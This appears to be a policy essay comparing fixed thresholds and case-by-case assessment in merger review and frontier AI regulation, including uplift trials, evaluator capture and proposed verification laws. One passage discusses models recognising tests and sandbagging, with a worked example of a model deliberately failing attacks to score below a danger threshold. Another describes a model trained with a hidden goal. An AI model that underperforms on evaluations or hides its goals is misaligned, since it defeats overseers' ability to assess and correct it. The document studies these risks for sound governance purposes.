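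If the model is right, the agencies could be a good deal stricter, at least in consumer goods, before they blocked many useful mergers, which are the false positives Easterbrook feared. But the result depends on an estimate of what blocked mergers would have done, which nobody can check. It also doesn't show whether the HHI is the best way to choose which mergers to block.

### The change in the HHI or its level

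The current guidelines are based on both the level of the HHI and how much a merger raises it. In 2022 the economists Volker Nocke and Michael Whinston argued, from theory and data, that agencies screening for unilateral effects should consider only the change.

A simple model shows why. Suppose that in each of two markets, two firms with 10 per cent shares merge. In the first market, four competitors have 20 per cent each, and the merger raises the HHI from 1,800 to 2,000. In the second, 80 competitors have 1 per cent each, and the merger raises it from 280 to 480. The agencies would presume harm only in the first market.

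In the standard model of firms that compete by deciding how much to sell, a firm's profit margin, as a fraction of the price, equals its market share divided by the elasticity of demand. The elasticity is the percentage by which total sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. If it is 2, each of the two firms, with a 10 per cent share, has a margin of 5 per cent (10 ÷ 2), so its costs are 95 per cent of the price.

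After the merger the combined firm has 20 per cent and wants a margin of 10 per cent. It can get this by selling less to raise the price, or by cutting its costs to 90 per cent of the price. The calculation doesn't depend on how the competitors divide the other 80 per cent, so the merger needs the same cost saving in both markets to leave customers no worse off. A screen that used only the change in the HHI (200 in each market) would treat the two alike.

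The argument covers only unilateral effects. Tacit coordination is easier with four competitors than with 80, so an agency worried about coordination still has a reason to look at the level of concentration.

Nocke and Whinston also thought the thresholds in the 2010 guidelines were probably too lax, unless mergers usually bring large savings. The agencies have since lowered them. *The structural presumption in the 2023 US Merger Guidelines* (Wohlleben and Bernardini, 2025) tests the new thresholds on simulated mergers. It finds that they miss fewer harmful mergers than the old ones but flag far more harmless ones, and that a screen based only on the change in the HHI may do better. This is weaker evidence than a retrospective, because the results of simulated mergers depend on the equations chosen, but none of the mergers is missing.

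### From computing to capability

The amount of computing used to train an AI model predicts very well how accurately the model will predict text. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had forecast this accuracy for GPT-4 by extrapolating from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. But OpenAI found some abilities harder to forecast. The small models also shared GPT-4's training method, whereas a compute threshold is used to compare models that different companies trained in different ways and in different years.

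Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, made this point in a 2024 paper, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that much smaller models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, overtook within a year. Training Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual approximation (180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens). Training Llama 3 8B took about a fifth as much, 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP (8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens).

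Hooker was writing just before developers found new ways to improve a model after its main training run. The Chinese company DeepSeek documented several of them in January 2025, in its report on a model called R1. The test in each case was the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils:

| What DeepSeek did | AIME score |
|---|---|
| Took its large base model as it was | 15.6% |
| Gave that model reinforcement learning | 71.0% |
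| Also let it write 64 answers to each question and take the most common | 86.7% |
| Gave a separate, smaller model its own reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
| Trained that smaller model on R1's worked answers instead | 72.6% |

The models in the first three rows all start from the same original training run, so a trigger that measured only that run could not distinguish them. California's count includes reinforcement learning, so it would be higher for the second row than for the first, although the extra computing was small relative to the improvement. No measure of training compute can distinguish the third row from the second, because the third row's extra computing happens while the model is in use.

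The last two rows show the effect of distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another. The smaller model improved more from training to imitate R1 than from training on its own attempts.

R1 itself scored about as well on this exam as OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest models available. But training R1's base model took only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the amount above which the EU presumes systemic risk.

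So training compute is a poor measure of what a given model can do. This is consistent with Transformer's argument for compute thresholds, that a new danger will probably appear first in one of the most heavily trained models, because DeepSeek was catching up with o1 rather than overtaking it. Regulators can still watch the largest training runs for early warning, but they can't use compute to identify all the dangerous models, and a list based on compute will become less accurate as methods improve.

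### From test scores to harm

Capability thresholds avoid this problem by measuring what a model can do, but they depend on the assumption that a model that does well in tests would significantly help someone trying to cause harm.

Developers could once use written tests to judge whether a model would help someone make biological weapons, because a model that knew less than an expert was unlikely to give a novice expert help. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Such tests can no longer rule out danger, as METR points out, but they do not prove it either. Assessing the danger now requires measuring how much more novices can do with a model than without one, a difference that researchers call uplift.

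Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured uplift on biology tasks done on a computer. Fifty-seven people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments worked on problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). The researchers had scores from experts working without AI for four of the sets, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them. The models on their own often did better than the novices using them.

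The largest trial in a real laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had a very different result. The researchers recruited 153 novices in the Boston area in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading AI models with the usual safety filters off. The other half had only the internet. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, both groups worked without human help on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

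Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The models may have helped despite this result. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. So few finished in either group that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also got further through most of the steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

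*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations and found a more ordinary cause for the result than many readers had assumed. They had taken it to mean that laboratory work needs hands-on skill that no chatbot can supply. In one task, participants had to choose materials and a method on paper before doing any physical work. The trial had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but only 12 of them (21 per cent) went on to succeed.

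Many participants had asked for both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a combination that could have worked, and as many as 12 of those (41 per cent) succeeded. Bad advice from the models explains part of the failure, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The trial's result is therefore a poor guide to current models and probably understates their risk.

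Whether a model is judged too dangerous can also depend on which measure a threshold uses. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Amazon in which people with a little scientific training planned hypothetical attacks, with or without a model. The researchers fixed their criteria in advance, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. One criterion was whether the instructions were as good as an expert teacher's, and the model sometimes met it in all four fields (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Another was whether the plans were significantly better than those people made with public tools, and the model met it only in the radiological field. A company whose policy used the first criterion would have had to act in three more fields than a company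 whose policy used the second.

Even a flawless laboratory trial would not measure harm itself, because an attacker also has to obtain materials, avoid arrest and release the weapon, and few people try. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts for the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 0.7 per cent when they were told to imagine that a new trial had found 25 per cent of novices succeeding with AI and 5 per cent without. They therefore judged that a fivefold increase in novices' success rate would roughly double the risk of such an outbreak. That estimate is an opinion, and nobody has measured how much laboratory gains affect actual harm.

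The trials also concentrate on novices. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases of worrying biological research that Anthropic found among Claude users who were scientists. A threshold set for novices may therefore miss the risk from scientists.

### Whether broader assessments do better

An assessor can weigh several tests together, but they are usually the same tests, with the same faults.

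The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Beam's developer tried to estimate the model's marginal risk before releasing it. Ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing model, and each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

With groups this small, the difference could hardly have been statistically significant. Suppose six of ten people with the new model had written a workable plan, against three of ten with the old one. If the models were equally helpful, chance alone would still produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 18 per cent of the time. An assessor can learn very little from a trial that cannot detect a doubling, however carefully they then consider the safeguards and the users.

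Assessments are also less reliable if a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked several models which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Shown one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Earlier research on "sandbagging" had shown that a model can follow instructions to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects and normally on everything else. A model would need both skills to hide its abilities during a test, but neither result shows that models do this of their own accord.

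Suppose a model can complete 70 per cent of a set of cyberattacks, and the danger threshold is 50 per cent. The model recognises that it is being tested in four out of five tests, and in those it deliberately fails half the attacks it could have completed. Its measured score is then 42 per cent (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 35), which is below the threshold. An assessor who starts from that score will also start by underestimating what the model can do.

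The assessor has more chances to notice when a model behaves differently because it is being tested. They can remove the clues that give a test away, look for signs of suspicion in the model's written reasoning, or compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. Rodriguez and colleagues' work shows the value of this kind of investigation, since the headline figures alone had suggested the wrong explanation. But a law could require the same checks before anyone applies a threshold.

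Expert judgement also has a mixed record. Before the laboratory trial's results were published, Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict them. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of people with AI would finish the core tasks, but only 5.2 per cent did. Virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off at 40 per cent. People with a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects came closest, at 16 per cent. This was one prediction about one trial, and everyone's forecast was too high, which is the cautious direction. Still, it is evidence against the idea that a panel of specialists will correct for weak tests.

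None of this research applies both a broad assessment and a fixed trigger to the same models and checks which better predicted harm. For catastrophic harm, that comparison may never be possible, because it would require a long run of disasters. The belief that broader assessments predict better therefore rests on the reasonable argument that more kinds of evidence should allow fewer mistakes, not on a record of results. Economists have started to build such a record for mergers by comparing what the agencies predicted with what later happened to prices.

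### Arguing over the measurement

A number can also mislead because it depends on a choice about how to measure it. In merger cases, that choice is where to draw the market's boundaries. American courts used to define hospital markets by where patients travelled, widening the area until few patients crossed its boundary. Suppose a town has two hospitals, each with a 50 per cent share of the local market, and 30 per cent of its people travel to a city for specialist care. The method might extend the market to include the city, reducing each hospital's share to 5 per cent. Merging the two would then raise the HHI by 50 points instead of 5,000. But few people in the town would drive to the city for routine care, such as having a broken arm set, so the lower figure would understate the loss of competition.

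The FTC lost a string of hospital cases while courts relied on this method. In 2002 its chairman, Timothy Muris, started a project to study completed hospital mergers. Vita and Osinski say the project contributed to the agency's later victories.

A similar dispute over which shops to count arose when Kroger tried to buy Albertsons. The FTC defined the market as supermarkets. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) replied that shoppers' habits had changed too much for that definition, and a wider market would have made the companies' shares smaller. A federal judge blocked the deal in December 2024. Kaplow wanted courts to stop defining markets at all, because the choice of market largely determines the share.

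Training compute is a count of physical operations, but people seldom count them directly. They usually estimate the total by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's base model has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the EU threshold. However, the model uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, and using that number gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. The lower figure is correct because it reflects the operations the chips performed.

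Other disputes can only be settled by convention. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers estimate their compute to within 30 per cent, so a model with a reported 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may be just over the threshold. The guidelines also include a rough test for when a modified model counts as a new one. A company that adapts someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the company can use 9 × 10²⁴ without taking on those duties, although DeepSeek's results suggest that a model can improve a lot with far less compute.

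California's definition of training compute does not mention compute used to train another model whose answers serve as training examples, so a developer could distil a model above the threshold into one below it.

The baseline is often the most important choice in a capability test. Suppose 5 per cent of novices succeed at a task with the internet, 15 per cent with the best model already on sale and 18 per cent with a new one. The new model adds 13 points compared with the internet, but only 3 compared with the best existing model. Amazon's researchers used the first kind of baseline and Beam's developer used the second. Both are defensible, but the second makes the test easier to pass each time a competitor releases a dangerous model. Defining a market more widely helps a merging company in much the same way, because including more alternatives makes the company's own share look smaller.

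Hovenkamp and Shapiro wanted judges to move the market's boundary and see whether the shares changed much. A regulator could run a similar check on an AI trigger by asking a developer for its compute with and without distillation, or for uplift against both baselines. The dispute over how to measure matters only if reasonable measurements put the model on different sides of the threshold, and a model like that needs a closer look.

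## Who controls the expert evidence

The company under review often pays the experts who define the market or test the model, or decides what they may see.

Expert capture occurs when the experts who supply technical evidence depend on the party being judged. Captured experts may still reach correct conclusions. An expert may depend on a company for payment, including possible future contracts, or may soften a criticism to keep receiving the company's data. An official who checks a company's evidence this year may want a job there next year. Shared assumptions are harder to notice. If everyone qualified to judge a question learned the same methods in the same few places, they can all make the same mistake even if the company pays none of them.

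A company can also get biased evidence from honest experts by choosing which of them to use. In the earlier comparison of 100 invented models, an honest assessment caught 95 per cent of the dangerous ones. Suppose a developer privately commissions three honest assessors, whose mistakes are independent, and shows the regulator only the most favourable report. All three will catch the danger in 86 per cent of dangerous models (0.95³), so the developer will have a clean report for the other 14 per cent. The loss from missed dangers alone is then 71.3, slightly more than the fixed trigger's total loss of 71.

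Being hired by one side also seems to affect experts' honest opinions. In a 2013 experiment, Daniel Murrie and colleagues gave 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists the same offenders' files to score. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and the others that the defence had. Those who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous.

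### Economists for hire

ProPublica's 2016 investigation *These Professors Make More Than a Thousand Bucks an Hour Peddling Mega-Mergers* describes the American market for merger testimony. Companies hire professors through a few consultancies, such as Compass Lexecon and Charles River Associates. Dennis Carlton of the University of Chicago charged at least $1,350 an hour, and ProPublica estimated that he had made about $100 million over his career. Compass Lexecon's parent company earned $447 million from economic consulting in 2015 and about $770 million in 2023.

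Some antitrust lawyers have described choosing experts for their conclusions. One told a conference that she liked to hire two economists if the client could afford it, because often one of them would not reach the conclusion she needed. Another told ProPublica that unwelcome predictions are sometimes withheld, and that legal privilege keeps the government from seeing them.

The experts also move between companies and government. At least seven professors on Compass Lexecon's payroll had been the Justice Department's top antitrust economist. Joshua Wright's former firm, Charles River, was involved in a third of the FTC's merger cases, so when he joined the agency in 2013, he needed a waiver to review deals on which the firm had advised. Scholars on both sides of the argument over the structural presumption have worked as experts. Jonathan Baker, who disputed Easterbrook's view of error costs,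 was a Compass Lexecon economist, and Carl Shapiro has been an expert for the government.

Economists from Compass Lexecon worked for both sides when several states accused Apple of fixing e-book prices with publishers. The states' expert, Baker, calculated that prices were 19 per cent too high. Apple's expert, Jonathan Orszag, first put the effect at about 15 per cent, then subtracted benefits to consumers and arrived at 1.9 per cent. Of the roughly 17-point difference between them, about 4 points came from their price estimates. The other 13 or so came from a judgement about what to count as a benefit, where a client's wishes can have the most influence.

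The experts reply that their opponents check their work. Carlton told an interviewer that academic journals do not require editors to rerun an author's numbers, but that in litigation the other side's expert reruns them. ProPublica's examples partly support him. The judge in the Apple case threw out part of Orszag's report. When AT&T tried to buy T-Mobile in 2011, government economists noticed that Carlton's model implied the mobile phone market would shrink by 90 per cent within a few years if the deal failed.

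But good checking does not guarantee a good decision. In 2006 Justice Department staff wanted to stop Whirlpool from buying Maytag, a rival appliance maker, and Shapiro supported them. Carlton argued that foreign manufacturers would keep prices down. The head of the antitrust division overruled his staff, and a later study found large price increases for clothes dryers. Outsiders usually cannot check the experts' work afterwards, because the expert reports are confidential and the government loses access to the companies' pricing data once it clears a deal. ProPublica's journalists picked striking cases, so their account shows how experts can mislead an agency but not how often they do.

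Judges have since had trouble with rival models. AT&T's purchase of Time Warner went to trial in 2018. Because the companies did not compete directly, the government could not use a market-share presumption and had to rely on Shapiro's model, which predicted that customers of rival television services would pay about 45 cents more a month. Carlton testified for AT&T that earlier deals of this kind had not raised prices. Judge Richard Leon found Shapiro's model unreliable and allowed the merger, and an appeals court upheld his decision.

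In 2020 Judge Victor Marrero allowed T-Mobile to merge with Sprint. He wrote that the two sides' expert models essentially cancelled each other out, so he relied more on what executives said in court and how the companies had behaved. A company's expert can therefore help it without persuading the judge. If the expert's model leads the judge to set aside both sides' calculations, the government loses its best evidence but still has the burden of persuasion.

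### Who tests AI models, and on whose terms

Developers run most of the tests on their own models. Government institutes also test some models. Anthropic, for example, submits its systems to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute before release. A few independent groups, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, do much of the remaining testing. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, says these groups "survive on whatever access they can negotiate".

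METR is more likely to depend on AI developers for access than for money. It has said that developers do not pay it for evaluations, though they have given it free use of their models. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but donors cannot give it Anthropic's internal data.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the companies they evaluate, or depend on them financially or operationally.

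That standard still permits evaluators with a weaker interest in the developer's success. Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the large consulting firm Accenture, announced in December 2025 that it was setting up a business group to sell services built on Claude. Accenture does not depend on Anthropic to survive, but it gains if customers trust Claude.

METR may publish its results, but Anthropic may remove non-public information. In return, METR may disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether any finding depends significantly on the removed material. When Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers could see that evidence was missing but could not use it to check the conclusions.

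METR depends on Anthropic for access, but so far this has not stopped it from publicly disagreeing with the company about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed the automated research threshold. The two agreed that the risk was low, however, so this was a mild test of METR's independence. A finding that Anthropic should withdraw its best-selling model would be a harder test, especially while Anthropic provides access voluntarily.

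### Licensed verifiers and registered evaluators

Two proposals in Congress would require outside evaluation. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its test methods for approval.

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating. It would instead have evaluators register with the department. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The evaluator would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that evaluators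 could certify themselves and the department could never set standards for them.

Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The payment rule would not prevent this, because an evaluator that earns $2 million a year whatever it finds would still lose the next year's fee if an unhappy client went elsewhere.

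Anthropic itself had warned of this danger in its June 2026 policy framework, which described "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the most generous evaluator. It suggested that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. It also proposed exploring licences, a common industry fund to pay evaluators, and a waiting period before evaluators could take certain jobs. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the October bill "represents the proposals" in that framework. Anthropic had presented most of these safeguards as options, so the bill does not flatly contradict the framework. But by leaving out licences and standards, Anthropic dropped protections against a problem it had identified.

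There are reasons to start outside evaluation without requiring licences. In its framework, Anthropic says that no mature group of independent evaluators exists yet, and it wanted outside evaluation to begin within six months of a law's enactment. The FRONTIER Act's verification duty would start up to a year after the department first licensed an organisation with the capacity to do the work, so it would never start if no applicant qualified. When Anthropic used a similar argument to limit outside review of its own Risk Reports, Williams and Freund replied that a promise to work with independent evaluation organisations would help create them.

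A licence also gives the government power over the experts, because officials could refuse or revoke licences to get the conclusions they wanted. Verifiers would then depend on the government instead of the developer. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its bill to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted it. That motive is self-interested, but the danger would also affect Anthropic's competitors.

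Supporters of the FRONTIER Act prefer licensed private verifiers to detailed rules. FAI, a think tank, says this approach uses the industry's specialists without writing technical standards into law. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, wants a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The Washington Examiner article argues against simply paying the government's institute to run the tests, because adequate tests do not exist yet and someone has to invent them quickly.

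The U.S. House bill would hold verifiers less accountable than Fathom suggests. It would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The main penalty is therefore losing the licence. The department would have to revoke it if models the verifier had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Since catastrophes are rare, a lenient verifier could keep its licence for years before anyone discovered its mistakes.

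Under the bill, each developer would also still choose its own verifier, so evaluator shopping could continue among the licensed organisations. Once chosen, though, the verifier would have a right to see unredacted records and interview staff, and it would have to describe any limits on its access. It would send its report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not withhold an unwelcome report from the government.

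### Whether a fixed trigger prevents capture

A compute threshold leaves a hired expert little to argue about because outsiders can check the compute figure by counting chips, whereas they cannot repeat a survey of a developer's staff. If evaluators are likely to be biased, this is a good reason to prefer a threshold, even when an honest case-by-case assessment would be more accurate.

Companies can still influence where lawmakers draw the line. California, for example, raised its revenue threshold after opponents objected. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. A company that wanted fewer duties could press for an increase at every review, while its critics would have to persuade Congress to lower the thresholds.

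Companies sometimes want a lower threshold. Anthropic proposed covering developers whose models require more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, if their revenue or spending was also high enough. This would change little for Anthropic, which the American laws already covered, but it would bring in some smaller competitors. The proposal could therefore favour Anthropic even if it is sensible.

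A company that influences a threshold affects how every model is judged until someone changes it, whereas a biased assessment affects one decision. But legislators usually debate thresholds in public, where the company's competitors and critics can object. Assessments happen many times, often with only the developer and its evaluator present, so they are harder for a small group of critics to follow.

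Someone must also decide when a model has crossed a trigger. For capability thresholds, this is usually the developer, which has a reason not to find that its model has crossed a threshold with burdensome requirements. OpenAI's announcement about Astra shows that a developer may still find that its model has crossed one. If an outside evaluator decides instead, all the problems of payment and access return.

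Fixed thresholds have the same limit in antitrust. Agencies can calculate the HHI, a measure of market concentration, from market shares in minutes, yet companies still hire economists to dispute how the market is defined and rebut the presumption that a merger is harmful. A fixed threshold reduces the number of questions a captured expert can influence, but it prevents capture only if outsiders can easily measure the quantity and crossing the threshold decides the outcome.

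### When auditors stopped depending on their clients

The best evidence on remedies comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year trial with 473 of these factories and reported the results in 2013.

About half of the factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the other factories and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

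Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. The new system reduced false reports that a factory was within the limits by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors. The factories also cut their pollution once they could no longer rely on a favourable report.

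The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Evidence from credit ratings suggests that the source of the fee matters by itself. In 1970 the rating agency Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie found in 2012 that Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's to the same bonds during those years, and that the gap disappeared once Standard & Poor's also charged the companies.

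Both random assignment and pooled fees would be harder to arrange for AI. If only three organisations can test for biological risk, a developer soon learns how strict each one is, so random assignment adds little uncertainty. A pool removes the developer's power to reward a lenient evaluator, but whoever runs the pool gains that power. Fixed contributions from all large developers and an independent administrator would reduce this problem. Neither random assignment nor pooled fees would give evaluators more access, which was less of a problem in Gujarat because inspectors could measure chimney emissions directly.

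An experiment at Anthropic shows how much access can matter. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. An evaluator with only a customer's access would have been in the fourth team's position, although one failure is weak evidence that access made the difference.

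Developers reasonably object to wide access, since every outsider with sensitive files is another target for thieves. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Evaluators can work on the developer's premises, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, but they then depend on the developer for their equipment too. A legal right of access, as in the FRONTIER Act, would at least prevent the developer from withdrawing access after a bad report.

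The same experiment suggests a substitute for Gujarat's repeat measurements. Regulators cannot check an evaluator's estimate of catastrophic risk against the true figure, but they could give evaluators models with known faults and record how many each evaluator finds. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Commerce Department order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings. Agreement between two verifiers is weaker evidence than finding a planted fault, because both may have used the same bad test.

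Publishing expert evidence lets many more people look for mistakes, and it discourages an expert from telling one client the opposite of what they told another. Publication works poorly when the most informative evidence is secret. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could see the unredacted reports, and state attorneys general who joined the scheme could ask the department to review a redaction they thought too broad. Officials would have to judge evidence that the public could not see, as merger agencies do now.

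Courts can also appoint their own experts, though federal judges seldom use their power to do so under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. In a 2002 price-fixing case, Judge Richard Posner recommended that the trial judge, who faced opposing economists, appoint a neutral expert. Posner knew the expert-witness business well, because he had helped found Lexecon (now Compass Lexecon) in 1977. A neutral expert has no client to please, but if judges give that expert's view special weight, the expert's mistakes are more likely to go unchallenged than those of a party's expert.

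None of these arrangements corrects an assumption that all the experts share. The virologists who forecast the results of the laboratory trial with novices had no obvious reason to favour any company, yet their forecasts were further off than anyone else's. Randomly assigning one of them to each developer would probably not have corrected the error. The researchers found it because they had recorded the forecasts before the results were published.

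## Who must prove what, how fast and at what cost

Expert evidence also takes time and money, and the form of a law affects who spends them and when. Kaplow argued in a 1992 article that rules usually cost more to create, because lawmakers have to settle the details in advance. Standards usually cost more afterwards, because companies have to guess what the law requires and a judge has to work it out in each case. A rule is therefore worth its higher initial cost when many similar cases will arise.

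Suppose a detailed rule for AI models costs $30 million to write and $100,000 to apply to each model, while a general duty of reasonable safety costs $2 million to write and $1.5 million to apply to each model. After 20 models, each approach has cost $32 million. With five releases a year, the rule takes four years to recover its extra writing cost, and it does so only if it is still usable by then. With 300 releases a year, it takes less than a month.

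Analysts expect only about 30 models to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2027, so the low figure is more accurate for the most heavily trained models. The high figure better fits smaller models and adapted versions of existing ones. If cost were the only consideration, regulators should assess frontier models individually and apply a fixed rule to the rest, most of which need no assessment.

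Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a law if they can find out cheaply what it requires. This matters less for frontier AI, because the few companies involved can afford good lawyers. But because there are so few, they can lower a standard by their own conduct, which they cannot do to a rule. If three of the five leading developers skip a safeguard, a judge may conclude that a reasonable developer does not need it.

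Merger review in the United States combines the two at a much larger scale. Companies filed 3,515 merger notifications in the 2023 financial year, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). At 37 hours each and $583 an hour, the old form would have cost them about $76 million. Only about 3 per cent of notified mergers lead to a "second request", an in-depth demand for documents, which cost each recipient an average of $4.3 million according to a 2014 estimate. At that average, second requests would cost roughly $450 million for 3 per cent of filers, or about 105 companies, and about $15 billion if every filer received one.

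Reviewing 30 frontier models at $4.3 million each would cost $129 million over several years. The largest developers could easily afford that, but the delay is a bigger problem. In merger review, a second request added 7.9 months on average. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, so a review of that length could keep a model off the market until its successors were nearly ready.

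### Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery

A presumption can produce a first decision much faster. On 27 February 2026, Paramount agreed to buy Warner Bros. Discovery for about $110 billion. The Justice Department had approved the deal, and Paramount planned to complete it in the week of 20 July, according to NPR's *Court ruling freezes Paramount-Warner Bros. merger for now*. On 13 July, twelve states sued and asked Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín to halt the deal while she considered the case. She held a hearing four days later. Law360's *Judge Open To TRO Blocking Paramount-Warner Bros. Deal* reports that she said the expected market share appeared to presumptively violate the Clayton Act. She granted the halt on 20 July, a week after the states sued.

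The *Order Granting Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the judge's reasons in ten pages. The states had proposed three markets but needed to succeed in only one, so she considered only the distribution of films that open widely in cinemas. The merged company would have had 27 per cent of that market, and the HHI would have risen by about 359 points to 2,074. A merger of companies with shares of 12 and 15 per cent would produce almost exactly that increase (2 × 12 × 15 = 360).

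Martínez-Olguín presumed that the merger was likely to be illegal from the 27 per cent share alone. That share is below the Supreme Court's 30 per cent, but she cited an earlier case in which a judge had applied the presumption at 28.4 per cent. The HHI figures also met the agencies' 2023 thresholds, though not the 2010 ones. The companies replied that the agencies' guidelines do not bind courts, but offered no evidence of their own about concentration. Joshua Wright had doubted that judges would accept the agencies' thresholds. Martínez-Olguín treated them as persuasive, but did not need them to reach her decision.

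The companies focused on the second *Baker Hughes* step, rebutting the presumption. Their economist said the states had misunderstood how film distribution works, and they argued that new distributors could easily enter the market. They relied heavily on *General Dynamics*, in which a coal company had shown that its sales figures were misleading. Martínez-Olguín thought the film companies' evidence, by contrast, at best created a dispute about the merger's effects. She refused to count any benefits in streaming, because courts do not let gains in one market excuse harm in another.

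The judge did not finish the three steps, because she had no full record and did not need one for a temporary halt. JURIST's *US federal judge freezes Paramount’s Warner Bros. purchase over antitrust concerns* (2026) notes that her order was not a finding that the states would win. The test used by federal courts in California and eight other western states required the states suing only to raise "serious questions" and show that the balance of hardships tipped sharply in their favour. The balance did, because a merger of this size would be very hard to undo, while the companies admitted that waiting would cost them nothing until the end of September.

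The halt could last only 14 days unless the judge extended it or the companies agreed to a later hearing. Daily Journal's *Paramount signals willingness to accept TRO* (2026) reports that Paramount was willing to accept this but wanted an early hearing on any longer halt, so that it could complete the deal before it had to start making steep monthly penalty payments.

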